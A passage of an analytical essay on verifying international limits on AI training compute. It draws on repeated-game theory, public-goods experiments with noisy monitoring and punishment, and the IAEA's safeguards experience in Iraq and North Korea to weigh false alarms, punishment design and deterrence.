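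Whether the alarm does harm depends on what the parties would have done without it. If they would have raced, even an alarm with f = 0.1 raises their payoff from 0 to 0.79, provided it detects cheating often enough to deter it. If they would have cooperated anyway, perhaps because both governments fear the technology or face legal limits at home, the same alarm lowers their payoff by 0.71, from 1.5 to 0.79.

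An outsider may not know whether a pair would have cooperated without the alarm. If the probability that they would have is q, the alarm is worth having when V > qc, or q < V/c. That means q must be below about 53% at f = 0.1 and below 69% at f = 0.05. An unreliable alarm is therefore easier to justify between rivals who distrust each other than between parties who were already cooperating without it.

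### Why most alarms are false when few parties cheat

Governments could limit the damage by ending an agreement only when an alarm is probably true. This is hard if violations are rare. Suppose inspectors watch data centres for a total of 1,000 site-months (one site-month is one data centre watched for a month), and a forbidden training run takes place in ten of them. A monitor with a detection probability of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 would catch nine of the ten forbidden runs and raise about 50 false alarms in the other 990 site-months. Only about 15% of the alarms would be true, even though the monitor classifies about 95% of site-months correctly.

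If forbidden runs occurred in 100 of the 1,000 site-months, 90 alarms would be true and 45 false, so two alarms in three would be true. Successful deterrence therefore makes each alarm less believable. In the limiting case, Green and Porter's cartel, nobody cheats, so every alarm is false, but the members still have to act on alarms to deter cheating.

A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. In the original example, requiring two positive results would leave about eight true alarms and two or three false ones, so 77% of the alarms would be true. The probability of detecting a violation would fall from 0.9 to 0.81. In an agreement with f = 0.05 per round, the same rule cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.0025 and raises V from 1.03 to 1.47. But reading the same power meter twice would not give independent errors, since a busy legal data centre would look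 suspicious both times. The second check needs different evidence, such as a visit or the operator's records, and it has to finish within the response window.

### Shorter and milder punishments

The cartel in Green and Porter's model survives false alarms because its price wars end. Limiting the length of the race also helps the two parties here. Suppose an alarm starts a race that lasts K rounds, after which both sides return to the agreement. They then lose only a share 1 − δᴷ of V instead of all of it, which multiplies both d and f in the formulas above by 1 − δᴷ.

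With d = 0.6 and f = 0.1, the results are:

| Length of the race after an alarm | Value of the agreement (V) | Does it deter cheating? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 1.38 if both comply | No |
| 2 rounds | 1.28 | Yes |
| 5 rounds | 1.10 | Yes |
| 10 rounds | 0.95 | Yes |
| Forever | 0.79 | Yes |

Two rounds of racing are enough to secure compliance, and the agreement is then worth 1.28 instead of 0.79. A longer race punishes honest parties without increasing compliance. With the shorter race, the alarm is worth having unless the parties were at least 85% likely to cooperate without it. In the earlier comparison, that threshold was 53%.

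There is a limit to what gentler punishment can recover. If the parties use a public lottery to set the punishment at exactly the level that deters, the equations for V and for deterrence combine into

V = c − (t − c)/(d/f − 1).

This formula does not depend on patience, so the parties lose something to false alarms however much they care about the future. The loss depends on d/f, the ratio of the alarm rate under cheating to the alarm rate under compliance. With d = 0.6 and f = 0.1, the ratio is 6 and V is 1.36. A more sensitive monitor with d = 0.9 and f = 0.3 catches 50% more cheating, but its ratio is only 3, and V falls to 1.15. No punishment of this type can sustain the agreement if the ratio is below about 1.5.

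The loss also shrinks if the commitment is less tempting to break. Green and Porter note that a cartel facing this problem does best to give up some profit in normal times, because fewer and shorter price wars are then enough to deter cheating. A compute cap could be loosened for the same reason. With a monitor that has d = 0.6 and f = 0.2, the strict cap is worth 1.15. If a looser cap lowers the value of compliance from 1.5 to 1.4 but cuts the gain from cheating from 0.7 to 0.3, the agreement is worth 1.25. The looser cap is therefore better with this monitor, although it would be worse with perfect monitoring.

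When an alarm identifies a suspect, the parties can replace the race with a payment. Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels used side payments as well as price wars to discourage cheating. In the example with d = 0.6 and f = 0.1, a fine of 1.4 is enough to deter cheating, which gains 0.7 but raises the chance of paying the fine by 0.5. An honest party will sometimes pay the fine after a false alarm, but its rival receives the money, so the pair loses nothing in total. A government might not, however, pay its main military rival after an alarm that it believed to be false.

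Whether to forgive an apparent violation can also depend on a party's record. *Cooperation Dynamics in Repeated Games of Adverse Selection* (Escobar and Llanes, 2015) models parties whose private circumstances change over time, so an apparently hostile act may be an honest signal of such a change. Patient players do best by tolerating these acts but counting them, and punishing only when the count becomes suspiciously high. A compute agreement could treat unexplained alarms the same way, with an allowance based on the number that honest operation would normally produce. The allowance has to be small if a single successful violation would be decisive.

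### Better signals, and when they backfire

Free information cannot hurt someone who decides alone (Blackwell's theorem), and a similar but more limited result holds for repeated games. In *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, Kandori (1992) compared two versions of a game in which all players see the same signal, with the signal in one version a garbled, noisier form of the signal in the other. Players with the sharper signal can sustain every average payoff that players with the noisier signal can. The result covers equilibria in which players don't randomize their actions. Intuitively, players with the sharper signal can act as if they had seen the noisier one.

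Kandori's result is consistent with the case of the two parties who lose 0.71 when they get an alarm. The result shows only that the better outcomes remain available, and they do here, because parties who would cooperate without an alarm can also cooperate while ignoring one. The loss comes from ending cooperation when the alarm goes off, perhaps because the treaty requires it or because no government could explain to its voters why it did nothing.

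Reporting too often can also make cooperation harder. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, separated three changes that are equivalent under perfect monitoring: a lower interest rate, shorter periods between decisions, and faster reporting of accumulated information. Under imperfect monitoring, a lower interest rate always makes cooperation easier, but shorter periods and faster reports make it harder when the interest rate is already low.

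A two-round example shows why. It keeps d = 0.6 and f = 0.1 but makes the parties more patient, with δ = 0.95. The inspectorate seals its first-round finding and publishes both findings after the second round. If both rounds produced alarms, a public lottery ends the agreement for good with a probability of about 54%. Otherwise the agreement continues. If both parties are honest, the chance of two false alarms is only 1%. Cheating in one round raises the chance of two alarms to 6%, which is enough to deter it. The agreement is then worth 1.43, compared with 1.36 under the best lottery after round-by-round reports.

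If the first finding leaks and it was clean, both parties know there can no longer be two alarms, so they can cheat in the second round without risk. Keeping the finding sealed lets one threatened punishment discourage cheating in both rounds. If the parties are very patient, longer batches let the same threat cover more rounds, but they also delay the response. A compute inspectorate has to stay within the response window, so it would want to batch only ambiguous findings and immediately report strong evidence of a large run.

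Kandori and Obara (2006), in *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited*, showed that players can sometimes do much better if they also take account of their own past actions, which nobody else sees. In one arrangement, each player occasionally breaks the agreement at random and punishes after a bad signal only if it has just broken the agreement itself. This works when a player's own violation makes the signal more revealing about the other player. Suppose alarms go off 10% of the time when both comply, 20% when one cheats and 80% when both do. A rival's cheating then doubles the chance of an alarm if the other party is complying, but quadruples it if that party is cheating too. No treaty could openly adopt such a scheme, and occasional violations of a compute cap might themselves be dangerous. But the result shows that treaties, which rely on public strategies, may not make the best use of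 a noisy signal.

More detailed monitoring can also help a firm choose where and when to cheat. In *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018) studied firms that divide up a market, with each selling only in its home territory. A firm that knows its rivals' prices and local demand can pick the most profitable territory to invade and the right price to charge there. With less information it has to guess, so invading is worth less on average. They found that privacy can therefore let a cartel sustain higher profits. In one of their examples, firms with more information always need to be at least as patient as firms with less in order to keep to the division.

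At least one real cartel seems to have worked this out. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner) examines a group of companies that rigged auctions by choosing the winner in advance. When the group worried about cheating, it kept the planned winning bid secret from the companies that had agreed to lose. A company tempted to cheat then didn't know how low it had to bid, and risked losing the auction anyway.

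An intermediary can also withhold only the details that make cheating attractive. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) models an intermediary, such as a pricing algorithm, that observes the state of the market and controls what competing firms learn about it. The firms' joint profit is highest when the intermediary reveals the exact state if it is below a cut-off, and otherwise reveals only that it is above the cut-off. If the state is the level of demand, the firms learn when demand is high but not how high, which makes it harder for them to save their cheating for when it is most profitable.

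A compute inspectorate could make a similar distinction. Each side needs to know whether its rival stayed under the cap so that it can respond to a violation. Knowing how many idle chips the rival has, or how close it is to its next model, may be more useful for deciding when to break the agreement.

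## Laboratory experiments with noisy records and weak penalties

The firms in Green and Porter's cartel know how often a low price wrongly suggests cheating, and can set the length of their price wars accordingly. Real people may be less careful. Economists often study this with public-goods games, in which each player can keep some money or put it into a common pot. The group earns most when everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping the money and still sharing in the pot. In some experiments, players see an unreliable record of who contributed and can fine one another. In others, they face a rule that they can break at little risk. Several of these experiments found that people were worse off with enforcement than without it, though some of the evidence is weaker than the published summaries suggest.

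### When one contribution in ten goes missing

In *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, Ambrus and Greiner (2012) studied 339 students in Australia, who played in fixed groups of three for 50 rounds. In each round, each player received 20 points and chose whether to keep or contribute all of them. A contribution paid 10 points to every member of the group, so the contributor lost a net 10 points and the other two gained 10 each. Each player earned 30 points if all three contributed and 20 if nobody did.

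After each round, the players saw a public record of what each had done. In three of the six versions of the game, this record was accurate. In the other three, a contribution had a 10% chance of showing up as no contribution, and the players knew this. The record always showed when a player kept the money, so in the terms of the basic game, the noisy versions had d = 1 and f = 0.1.

The versions also differed in whether players could punish each other. A player could give up 1 point to take 3 points from another under regular punishment, or 6 under strong punishment.

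| Average per player per round | No punishment | Regular punishment | Strong punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate record: contribution | 5.59 | 12.40 | 17.61 |
| Accurate record: net earnings | 22.80 | 23.66 | 25.45 |
| Noisy record: contribution | 4.04 | 9.60 | 16.04 |
| Noisy record: net earnings | 22.02 | 19.10 | 23.48 |

With an accurate record, average earnings rose as punishment got stronger. With a noisy record, regular punishment more than doubled contributions, but players earned less than they did without it. The extra contributions were worth about 2.8 points per player per round, while punishment cost about 5.7, counting what the punishers paid and what their targets lost. Strong punishment cost about 4.5 points but brought in extra contributions worth 6.0.

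The fall from 22.02 to 19.10 plausibly reflects harm from regular punishment, but this experiment alone doesn't establish it. According to the published abstract, regular punishment significantly lowers net payoffs. But when Ambrus and Greiner compared the groups' average earnings with a rank test, they got p = 0.319, so a gap of this size could easily be chance. Their regression, which uses all six versions and allows for trends over time, finds a loss of about 2.9 points, significant at the 5% level. The two results might disagree because a few groups punished very heavily, since a rank test ignores the size of differences. Each version had only about 20 groups. The evidence that strong punishment does better than regular punishment under noise is firmer (p = 0.033).

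Noise in the record cut earnings from 23.66 to 19.10 (p = 0.024) when players could use regular punishment, but it made no significant difference when they could not punish.

### Honest players who stop contributing

When records are noisy, some players are punished even though they contributed, and some of them then stop contributing. Ambrus and Greiner estimate that each point of punishment made a player who had kept the money about 4 percentage points more likely to contribute in the next round. It made a player who had contributed less likely to do so again, by about 10 percentage points.

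Contributors whose record was wrong reacted less negatively to punishment than other contributors did, presumably because they could see the mistake, but punishment still made them slightly less likely to contribute. Noise also increased the regular punishment of players whose contributions were recorded correctly, from 0.21 to 0.41 points per round. Some players may have been punishing earlier offences. The screen listed the other two players in random order each round, so anyone doing this could easily have punished the wrong person.

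Strong punishment worked better even though a larger share of the "no contribution" records were false. About 80% of players contributed under strong punishment, so roughly 29% of these records were mistakes, compared with 8% under regular punishment. Most groups soon reached full contribution, so there were fewer such records to punish.

These results don't show that an intermediate amount of monitoring is worst. Ambrus and Greiner varied the punishment and whether the record was noisy, but the record covered every player in every round. The U-shape in their abstract is across levels of punishment, from none to severe. For a compute agreement, the experiment provides evidence about how strongly to respond to an alarm that is sometimes false, but little about how many data centres to inspect.

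### Varying the quality of the information

Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni varied the quality of the information in *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*. In their experiment, 192 people in Bonn played in groups of four for ten rounds. In each round, players contributed 0 to 20 points and then saw a figure for what each of the others had contributed. Depending on the version, this figure was correct 100%, 90% or 50% of the time and random otherwise. In all but one version, players could spend 1 point to take 3 from someone else.

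Players punished on 13% of occasions when the figures were always right and on 25% when the figures were right half the time, although Grechenig and colleagues had expected people to punish less as the information got worse. Individual punishments became slightly milder, but not by enough to offset the increase in frequency.

| Version | Average contribution | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment, 50% accurate | 8.8 | 35.3 |
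| Punishment, 50% accurate | 11.3 | 31.2 |
| Punishment, 90% accurate | 16.4 | about 35.5 |
| Punishment, 100% accurate | 16.8 | 36.7 |

Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a harmful middle range of monitoring. Without punishment, the accuracy of a group's information hardly mattered, since contributions averaged 9.2 with perfect information in an earlier experiment and 8.8 with poor information here. When information was only 50% accurate, adding punishment reduced each player's earnings by about 4 points per round (p = 0.007). At 90% accuracy, groups with punishment earned the same as those without it, and at 100% they earned slightly more.

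But among groups that could punish, average earnings rose with every improvement in accuracy. A group that already punishes therefore has reason to want better information, however accurate its information is now, though a group with poor information should hesitate before it starts punishing.

Ten rounds is a short time for punishment to produce gains, and the gains did grow in the second half of the game with perfect information, but not with 50% accuracy. Players who had contributed at least the average cut their next contribution by about half a point for each punishment point they received. Worse information didn't clearly soften this reaction, even though it meant the punisher might have been misled. Grechenig and colleagues conclude that rules should demand a high standard of proof before anyone punishes, even if this prevents punishment altogether where information is poor.

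A follow-up, *Self-governance in noisy social dilemmas* (Nicklisch, Putterman and Thöni, 2017), let players pay for more accurate information. The 240 participants started each round with information that was right half the time, and could buy one step up to 75% accuracy or two steps up to 100%. In 95% of cases they bought either nothing or full accuracy. Only 14% of those who bought nothing punished someone in a given round, compared with 45% of those who had paid.

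At a price of 0.2 points per step, players bought about 1.1 steps on average and contributed about 15 of their 20 points. At 1 point per step, they bought about half as much information, contributed about 11 points and earned less overall. When purchases were public, players contributed more if others in their group had bought more information, as if they took this as a warning. All versions allowed punishment, so the experiment can't show whether these groups would have done better without it. It does suggest that people punish on bad evidence partly because they have no way to get better evidence. A compute agreement could give its members a similar choice by letting them request a closer inspection before they respond to an alarm.

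### A weakly enforced rule in rural Colombia

The players in those games enforced cooperation themselves. *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out* (Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis, 1999) studied a rule imposed from outside, with occasional audits. In three areas of rural Colombia where people depend on local forests, 112 villagers played in groups of eight. Each villager decided how many months a year, from 0 to 8, to spend cutting firewood. Cutting more earned a villager more but damaged the water supply that all eight shared. The group did best if everyone cut for one month. If everyone had considered only their own earnings, each would have cut for six months and received about 24% of the best possible payoff.

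For at least the first eight rounds there was no rule and no talking, and the villagers cut for about 4.4 months on average, well below the six months that standard theory predicts for selfish players. Five of the 14 groups then faced a rule that nobody should cut for more than one month. Each villager had a 1 in 16 chance of an audit in each round, and the fine was 100 points for every extra month. The expected fine was therefore only 6.25 points per extra month, too small to make compliance worthwhile for a selfish player. Standard theory still predicted that the rule would help, by reducing selfish players' cutting from six months to five.

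At first the rule worked very well, but the improvement soon wore off.

| Regulated groups | Average months of cutting | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| Last three rounds before the rule | not significantly different from 4.13 | 403 |
| First three rounds under the rule | 2.60 | 537 |
| Last three rounds compared under the rule | 4.13 | 366 |

By the end, the villagers were cutting about as much as before the rule, but their earnings had fallen from 403 to 366 points. Fines explain about half of this loss, since a villager who cut for 4.13 months would have paid about 20 points per round on average. In a real village, that money might go to a public budget instead of disappearing.

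One regulated group behaved differently and was earning 641 points per round by the end. In the other four, earnings fell from 373 before the rule to 296, and the villagers were choosing almost exactly what would maximize their own payoffs. Cardenas and colleagues call this crowding-out, meaning that the rule displaced the concern for others that had restrained people before.

The nine groups without a rule could instead talk for three minutes between rounds. Their cutting fell from 4.39 months to 3.53, their earnings rose from 370 to 471, and both improvements lasted.

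The experiment had only five regulated groups, and one of them contradicts the main result. There was no comparison group that continued without either a rule or communication, so some of the late decline might have happened anyway, although cutting had been fairly steady until the rule began. Across all nine regulated rounds in the comparison, average earnings rose from 377 to 449. The evidence that the rule did harm comes from the final rounds, which are a reasonable place to look for a long-run effect but don't show a loss over the whole game.

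### Why a weak penalty can be worse than none

In two of the three studies in *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 1999), people cooperated less under weak surveillance and penalties than under none. The second study suggested that people tended to see the choice as an ethical decision when there was no penalty and as a business decision when there was one. The third supported the idea that whether people take a penalty's strength into account depends on which kind of decision they think they face. A weak penalty would then lead people to calculate whether complying is in their interest, while giving them little reason to comply.

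A compute cap shows when this would matter. Suppose that 60% of companies would keep the cap out of conviction and that the rest cheat whenever they gain from it. With the payoffs of the basic game, companies stop gaining from cheating at d = 0.32. Suppose also that introducing inspections leads a third of the convinced companies to treat compliance as a business decision.

| Detection probability | Companies that comply |
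|---|---|
| No monitoring | 60% |
| Above 0 but below 0.32 | 40% |
| 0.32 or more | 100% |

Weak monitoring is harmful here because some compliance was voluntary, monitoring displaced part of it, and detection stayed below the deterrence threshold. If any of these conditions fails, the harm disappears. For example, two rivals who would race without monitoring have no voluntary compliance for inspectors to crowd out.

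Loss of trust is another possible explanation. People may take a penalty as a sign that others would cheat without it, and those who cooperate only when they expect others to may then stop. The Colombian results fit this too, since cutting rose as the villagers learned that others were breaking the rule.

Many disappointing results may occur simply because the penalties are too weak. Sousa (2010) found that punishment couldn't promote cooperation in a public-goods game when enforcement was unlikely. This explains why a weak penalty fails to help, but not why people would cooperate less than they would with no penalty.

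Aquino, Gazzale and Jacobson (2015), in *When Do Punishment Institutions Work?*, studied punishment in a game between employers and workers, with 216 students playing both roles. The employer offered a wage, and the worker chose an effort level from 0 to 3. Effort reduced the worker's earnings but raised the employer's by much more. In some versions, the employer could announce fines for low effort in advance. The employer paid 1 point to take away either 1 point (weak fines) or 3 points (strong fines) from the worker.

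Average effort was 1.06 without fines, 0.59 with weak fines and 1.30 with strong ones. Employers who could announce weak fines cut their wage offers from 49 points to 33, and workers responded to the lower pay with lower effort. Many employers also set the fines so badly that in 63% of cases doing nothing was still the worker's most profitable choice. Workers' resentment explained little of the drop in effort. They chose less than the most profitable effort in only 21 of 180 cases under weak fines, and for a given wage they worked about as hard as workers who faced no fines.

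Even a perfectly designed weak fine could make an effort of only 1 worthwhile, slightly less than workers had been giving in return for good wages. The total gain from employing someone, minus the cost of punishment, fell from 26 points to 10 with weak fines but was 27 with strong fines.

Aquino and colleagues thus place much of the blame on the people who hold the power to punish. In a compute agreement, a government that wins the right to inspect a rival might similarly offer fewer inducements in return, such as access to chips or shared safety research, because it thinks inspection makes them unnecessary. If the inspections are weak, it will have given up inducements that worked without gaining an effective substitute.

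### From students and villagers to governments and companies

The main results have some independent support. Grechenig and colleagues and Ambrus and Greiner, working separately and with different games, both found that punishment is much less useful when information is noisy. Aquino and colleagues reproduced an older finding that announced fines can reduce effort. Follow-up studies have tended to change the original designs instead of repeating them. For instance, *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* (Duell and colleagues, 2023) studies groups that see their total output accurately but individual contributions only through noise, and that can commit to punishing everyone if cooperation falls short of a target. The evidence that noise makes punishment less useful is therefore stronger than the evidence on the size of the effect, and the loss that Ambrus and Greiner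 found with regular punishment still needs a close replication.

Kopelman, Weber and Messick (2002), in *Factors Influencing Cooperation in Commons Dilemmas*, cite evidence that laboratory and field studies usually find effects of similar kind and size. This gives some reason to expect the results to hold for people outside the laboratory, but no government or company took part in any of the experiments here. The students in Bonn had to decide immediately from one unreliable number, whereas a government can consult analysts, ask for an explanation and wait for a second source before it responds, if the response window is long enough.

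Inspectors may also judge evidence more carefully than rivals do. In *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, Baumann and Friehe had an outsider decide whether to punish someone who might have taken from another player. The quality of the evidence affected how often outsiders punished, but the size of the harm did not. Potential offenders responded strongly to the chance of punishment but not to its severity. In *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2016) found that players' willingness to hand punishment to a central authority depended on how well they could observe one another and on whether cooperators escaped punishment. These results favour having a neutral body assess alarms before any member acts on them, although rival powers may not accept its verdicts.

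The errors differ as well. Ambrus and Greiner's record produced only false alarms, while the Colombian auditors missed most violations but never accused an honest villager. A compute monitor would probably make both kinds of mistake. The stakes are also much higher with compute, because a group that loses a round of a public-goods game can recover in the next one, while a successful breakout might be permanent.

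Crowding-out seems a greater danger with companies than with rival states. Some developers may limit their training runs because their staff or founders believe they should, and a token audit could lead them to consider what they can get away with instead. The auditors in the White House accord might have this effect, since the accord attaches no penalty to what they find. Two governments that already expect the worst of each other have less goodwill to lose. The experiments with noisy records are more relevant to them, because a state that has kept its promise and is punished anyway may decide there was no point in keeping it.

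## IAEA safeguards on declared sites in Iraq and North Korea

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out inspections, called safeguards, to check whether countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. It sets its error rates before inspectors start measuring, which matters to governments that keep their promises but could still be accused of cheating. Until the 1990s, inspectors mostly checked material that governments had declared. They did this in Iraq for years and missed a weapons programme. In North Korea, they soon found signs of cheating but could not get the access they needed to prove it.

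### Turning a promise into numbers

The IAEA counts nuclear material because inspectors cannot measure peaceful intent. Its unit is the significant quantity, roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA also estimates how long a well-prepared state would need to turn each kind of material into metal weapon parts.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
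|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The conversion time corresponds to the response window. An IAEA glossary from 2001 listed detection goals of one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium outside spent fuel, three months for the same materials inside it, and a year for low-enriched uranium. The 2022 edition ties the timing of checks to a separate plan for each state. Under the older goals, inspectors could meet the one-month goal and still discover a diversion of plutonium metal only after the state had made it into weapon parts, though the state would still have had to assemble the weapon.

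Inspectors also choose how likely they want to be to catch a theft. Suppose a store holds 100 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each, so a state that wants 8 kg has to empty at least four. The IAEA's formula for the number of containers to check is

n = N(1 − β^(1/D)),

where N is the number of containers, β is the accepted chance of missing the theft, and D is the smallest number of containers the state has to empty. A 90% chance of detection requires 44 checks. The glossary's medium level, 50%, requires 16, and its low level, 20%, requires only 6.

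A state might instead take a little from every container, or from the pipes of a working plant. Inspectors look for this with material accounting, which works like a shop's stocktake:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock.

Plants that handle liquids or powders nearly always have some material unaccounted for, because measurements are imprecise and residue sticks to the equipment. For a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel, the IAEA expects a standard error of about 1%. If 800 kg passes through between stocktakes, the standard error is 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, inspectors would raise an alarm only when at least about 19 kg seemed to be missing, and they would catch a real loss of 8 kg just 9% of the time. A 5% false-alarm rate would raise detection to 26%, still below the 32% deterrence threshold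 in the basic game, and would lower the ratio of detections to false alarms from about nine to five. The IAEA therefore also uses seals and cameras to maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the material has been.

Inspectors start from a list that the inspected government supplies, so N in the sampling formula counts only the containers the government has declared. If the government makes plutonium in a building it has kept off the list, inspectors can meet their 90% target every year without ever visiting that building.

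### Clean reports from Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT as a state without nuclear weapons, then ran a weapons programme that went undetected for a decade. According to *Timeline Iraq* (Baute, 2004), much of the work took place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre. Baute, who directed the IAEA's Iraq office, blames governments' shared assumption that states would keep their pledges, which left inspectors to verify only declared material and installations.

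On 27 November 1990, nearly four months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the IAEA announced that its inspectors could account for all the safeguarded material in Iraq. Two weeks later, a British MP asked the Foreign Office minister Douglas Hogg to seek a report on how reliable the inspection had been. Hogg declined, saying "we have confidence in the IAEA's safeguards inspection procedures" (Hansard, 1990). By November 1991, he was telling Parliament that the inspectors' reports had shown no significant diversion but that Iraq had still circumvented safeguards (Hansard, 1991).

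The inspectors' narrow finding seems to have been correct. During the bombing, Iraq had moved its irradiated highly enriched uranium to underground silos in the countryside. When the inspectors returned after the war, Iraqi officials revealed the location and helped to verify the material (IAEA Bulletin, 1992). But Iraq's declaration of 27 April 1991 covered only material it had declared before the war. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and left out uranium-processing plants elsewhere. Even the declared stock had not been safe, since Baute notes that in 1995 Iraq gave details of an attempt to recover highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel.

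Whether the clean reports did harm depends on how outsiders interpreted them. Suppose a government sees a 20% chance that a state has a weapons programme, and thinks that one programme in three would use declared material. If inspectors catch 90% of the programmes that do, a clean report should lower the government's estimate to about 15%. If the government wrongly believes that inspectors would catch 90% of all programmes, it will lower its estimate to about 2%. Blackwell's theorem does not rule out harm from this mistake, because it assumes that the recipient of a signal knows how reliable the signal is.

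Hogg's first answer seems to make the mistake, because he cited his confidence in the inspections as his reason for not asking further. It doesn't show that a more cautious report would have changed British policy. Other governments had not been reassured. Kelley (2023), who took part in the later inspections in Iraq, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that the coalition fought the 1991 war partly to end suspected work on weapons of mass destruction. The inspections certainly failed to detect the programme, and the reassurance they gave plausibly did further harm, though that harm is hard to measure.

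The discovery also severely shook public confidence in the whole safeguards system, according to *Lessons from post-war Iraq for the international full-scope safeguards regime*, an article in Arms Control Today. This may have hurt honest states, because a clean report about them now carried less weight too.

### North Korea's samples

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. That May, it declared its nuclear material and installations, including a nearly finished plant for extracting plutonium from spent fuel. The head of the IAEA later told the UN Security Council that North Korea had reported separating a small quantity of plutonium there in 1990.

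Extracting plutonium from fuel leaves liquid waste, which should match the plutonium extracted. In North Korea the two didn't match, which suggested that the country had more plutonium than it had declared, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002). In a statement published by the United Nations (1995), North Korea attributed part of the mismatch to the IAEA's calculations and the rest to a 1975 experiment, after which it said scientists had poured the leftover solution into the waste tank.

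The IAEA asked to visit two sites that seemed to store nuclear waste, where samples might have shown how much plutonium North Korea had separated. North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military installations, according to an account on a United Nations website. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection, which the safeguards agreement allowed in addition to routine visits. North Korea rejected the demand and on 12 March gave notice that it would leave the NPT. It suspended the withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect, according to a report at the time by WISE, an anti-nuclear group.

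For the next year North Korea let inspectors do little more than service their cameras and seals. Then, in May 1994, it hastily unloaded the fuel from its small reactor at Yongbyon. The IAEA had wanted to examine that fuel to find out whether it was the reactor's first load, as North Korea claimed. If it was not, an earlier load could have supplied undeclared plutonium. Inspectors knew the fuel was coming out, but they could not stop North Korea from removing it in a way that prevented them from reconstructing its history.

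A visit by former US president Jimmy Carter defused the crisis, and in October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its reactors and its plutonium plant, and in return the United States agreed to arrange for new power reactors of a different type. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze, but 17 rounds of technical talks made no progress on the key questions about the original declaration.

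In October 2002 American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a uranium enrichment programme, a second route to a bomb. Shipments of heavy fuel oil to North Korea under the deal were suspended from December. North Korea ended the freeze, began cutting the IAEA's seals on 22 December, and ordered the inspectors out five days later. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the NPT.

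### What the limited safeguards achieved

Defenders of safeguards on declared sites can argue that the safeguards made cheating harder, even though they look like a failure judged by how these two cases ended. Iraq could not divert its declared uranium without a good chance that inspectors would notice, which gave it a reason to build secret plants. That work took years, and Iraq still had no bomb when the 1991 war began. The IAEA's glossary describes deterrence as essentially impossible to quantify but likely to rise with the ability to detect. Iraq's case is consistent with that, although its programme would have needed time and money even without inspectors.

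The case for safeguards is stronger in North Korea. Without the 1992 inspections, outsiders would have had no samples to compare with the declaration. The alarm those inspections raised eventually led to the freeze, and inspectors watched the frozen plants for about eight years. Without inspectors, North Korea could have spent those years producing plutonium.

Activity seems to have moved out of the inspectors' reach in both countries. Iraq worked in undeclared buildings, and North Korea turned to uranium enrichment while its plutonium plants were frozen. North Korea may have wanted both routes anyway, so the freeze need not have caused the shift. Even if it did, North Korea gave up a route it had already built for one it still had to develop. Moving activity undermines monitoring completely only when the hidden route is about as quick and cheap as the visible one. This may be closer to true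 of compute than of plutonium, since training runs are easier to move.

The weak point in North Korea was the response once a violation was detected. North Korea broke its safeguards agreement and was later promised new reactors, so in the basic game its payoff after getting caught may not have been far below its payoff for complying. Responding also carried risks for the inspectors. Kelley finds that the IAEA has been reluctant to use special inspections, with only two minor exceptions (Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993), and argues that it has in practice forfeited the right to them. If using a right is likely to cause a crisis, inspectors will seldom use it, and Tsebelis's model then predicts more violations.

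### What the Additional Protocol changed

The IAEA began a reform programme in 1993 that led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, a supplement to a state's safeguards agreement. *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of recorded conversations from the US national laboratory PNNL, traces the programme to events in Iraq, North Korea and South Africa. South Africa had secretly built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them.

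Traditional safeguards mainly tested whether a state's declaration was correct, and the protocol helps inspectors test whether it is also complete. A state that accepts the protocol must report on things such as its uranium mines and its exports of specialised material. Inspectors gain access to more places and can take environmental samples at locations they choose. They wipe a surface with a very clean cloth, and a laboratory measures individual particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across, which can reveal past as well as present work.

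Baute believes that with these powers inspectors would have stopped Iraq from doing most of its secret work at Tuwaitha. This claim is counterfactual but sensible, since the buildings stood on a site the IAEA already knew. A compute agreement could easily do the same by opening the whole of a declared data-centre site to inspectors instead of only the listed halls.

If the IAEA finds no sign of undeclared material or activities in a state with the Additional Protocol, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful use. It first did so in 1999. By about 2021, the protocol was in force in 136 states, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements, according to the IAEA.

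The protocol leaves several gaps:

- **Consent.** States choose whether to accept it, and those with something to hide have the most reason to refuse. A state can also stop applying it, as Iran did in 2021.
- **Search.** Inspectors need some reason to visit a particular place. The protocol provides for sampling across a wide area, but only after the IAEA's governing board approves the method.
- **Weapons work.** The IAEA specialises in tracking nuclear material. Kelley writes that verifying the development and destruction of South Africa's actual weapons was beyond its capability.
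- **Refusal.** Inspectors caught North Korea's discrepancy without the protocol. What they lacked was a way to make a government open the door, and the protocol does not supply one.

### When exposing a violation spreads it

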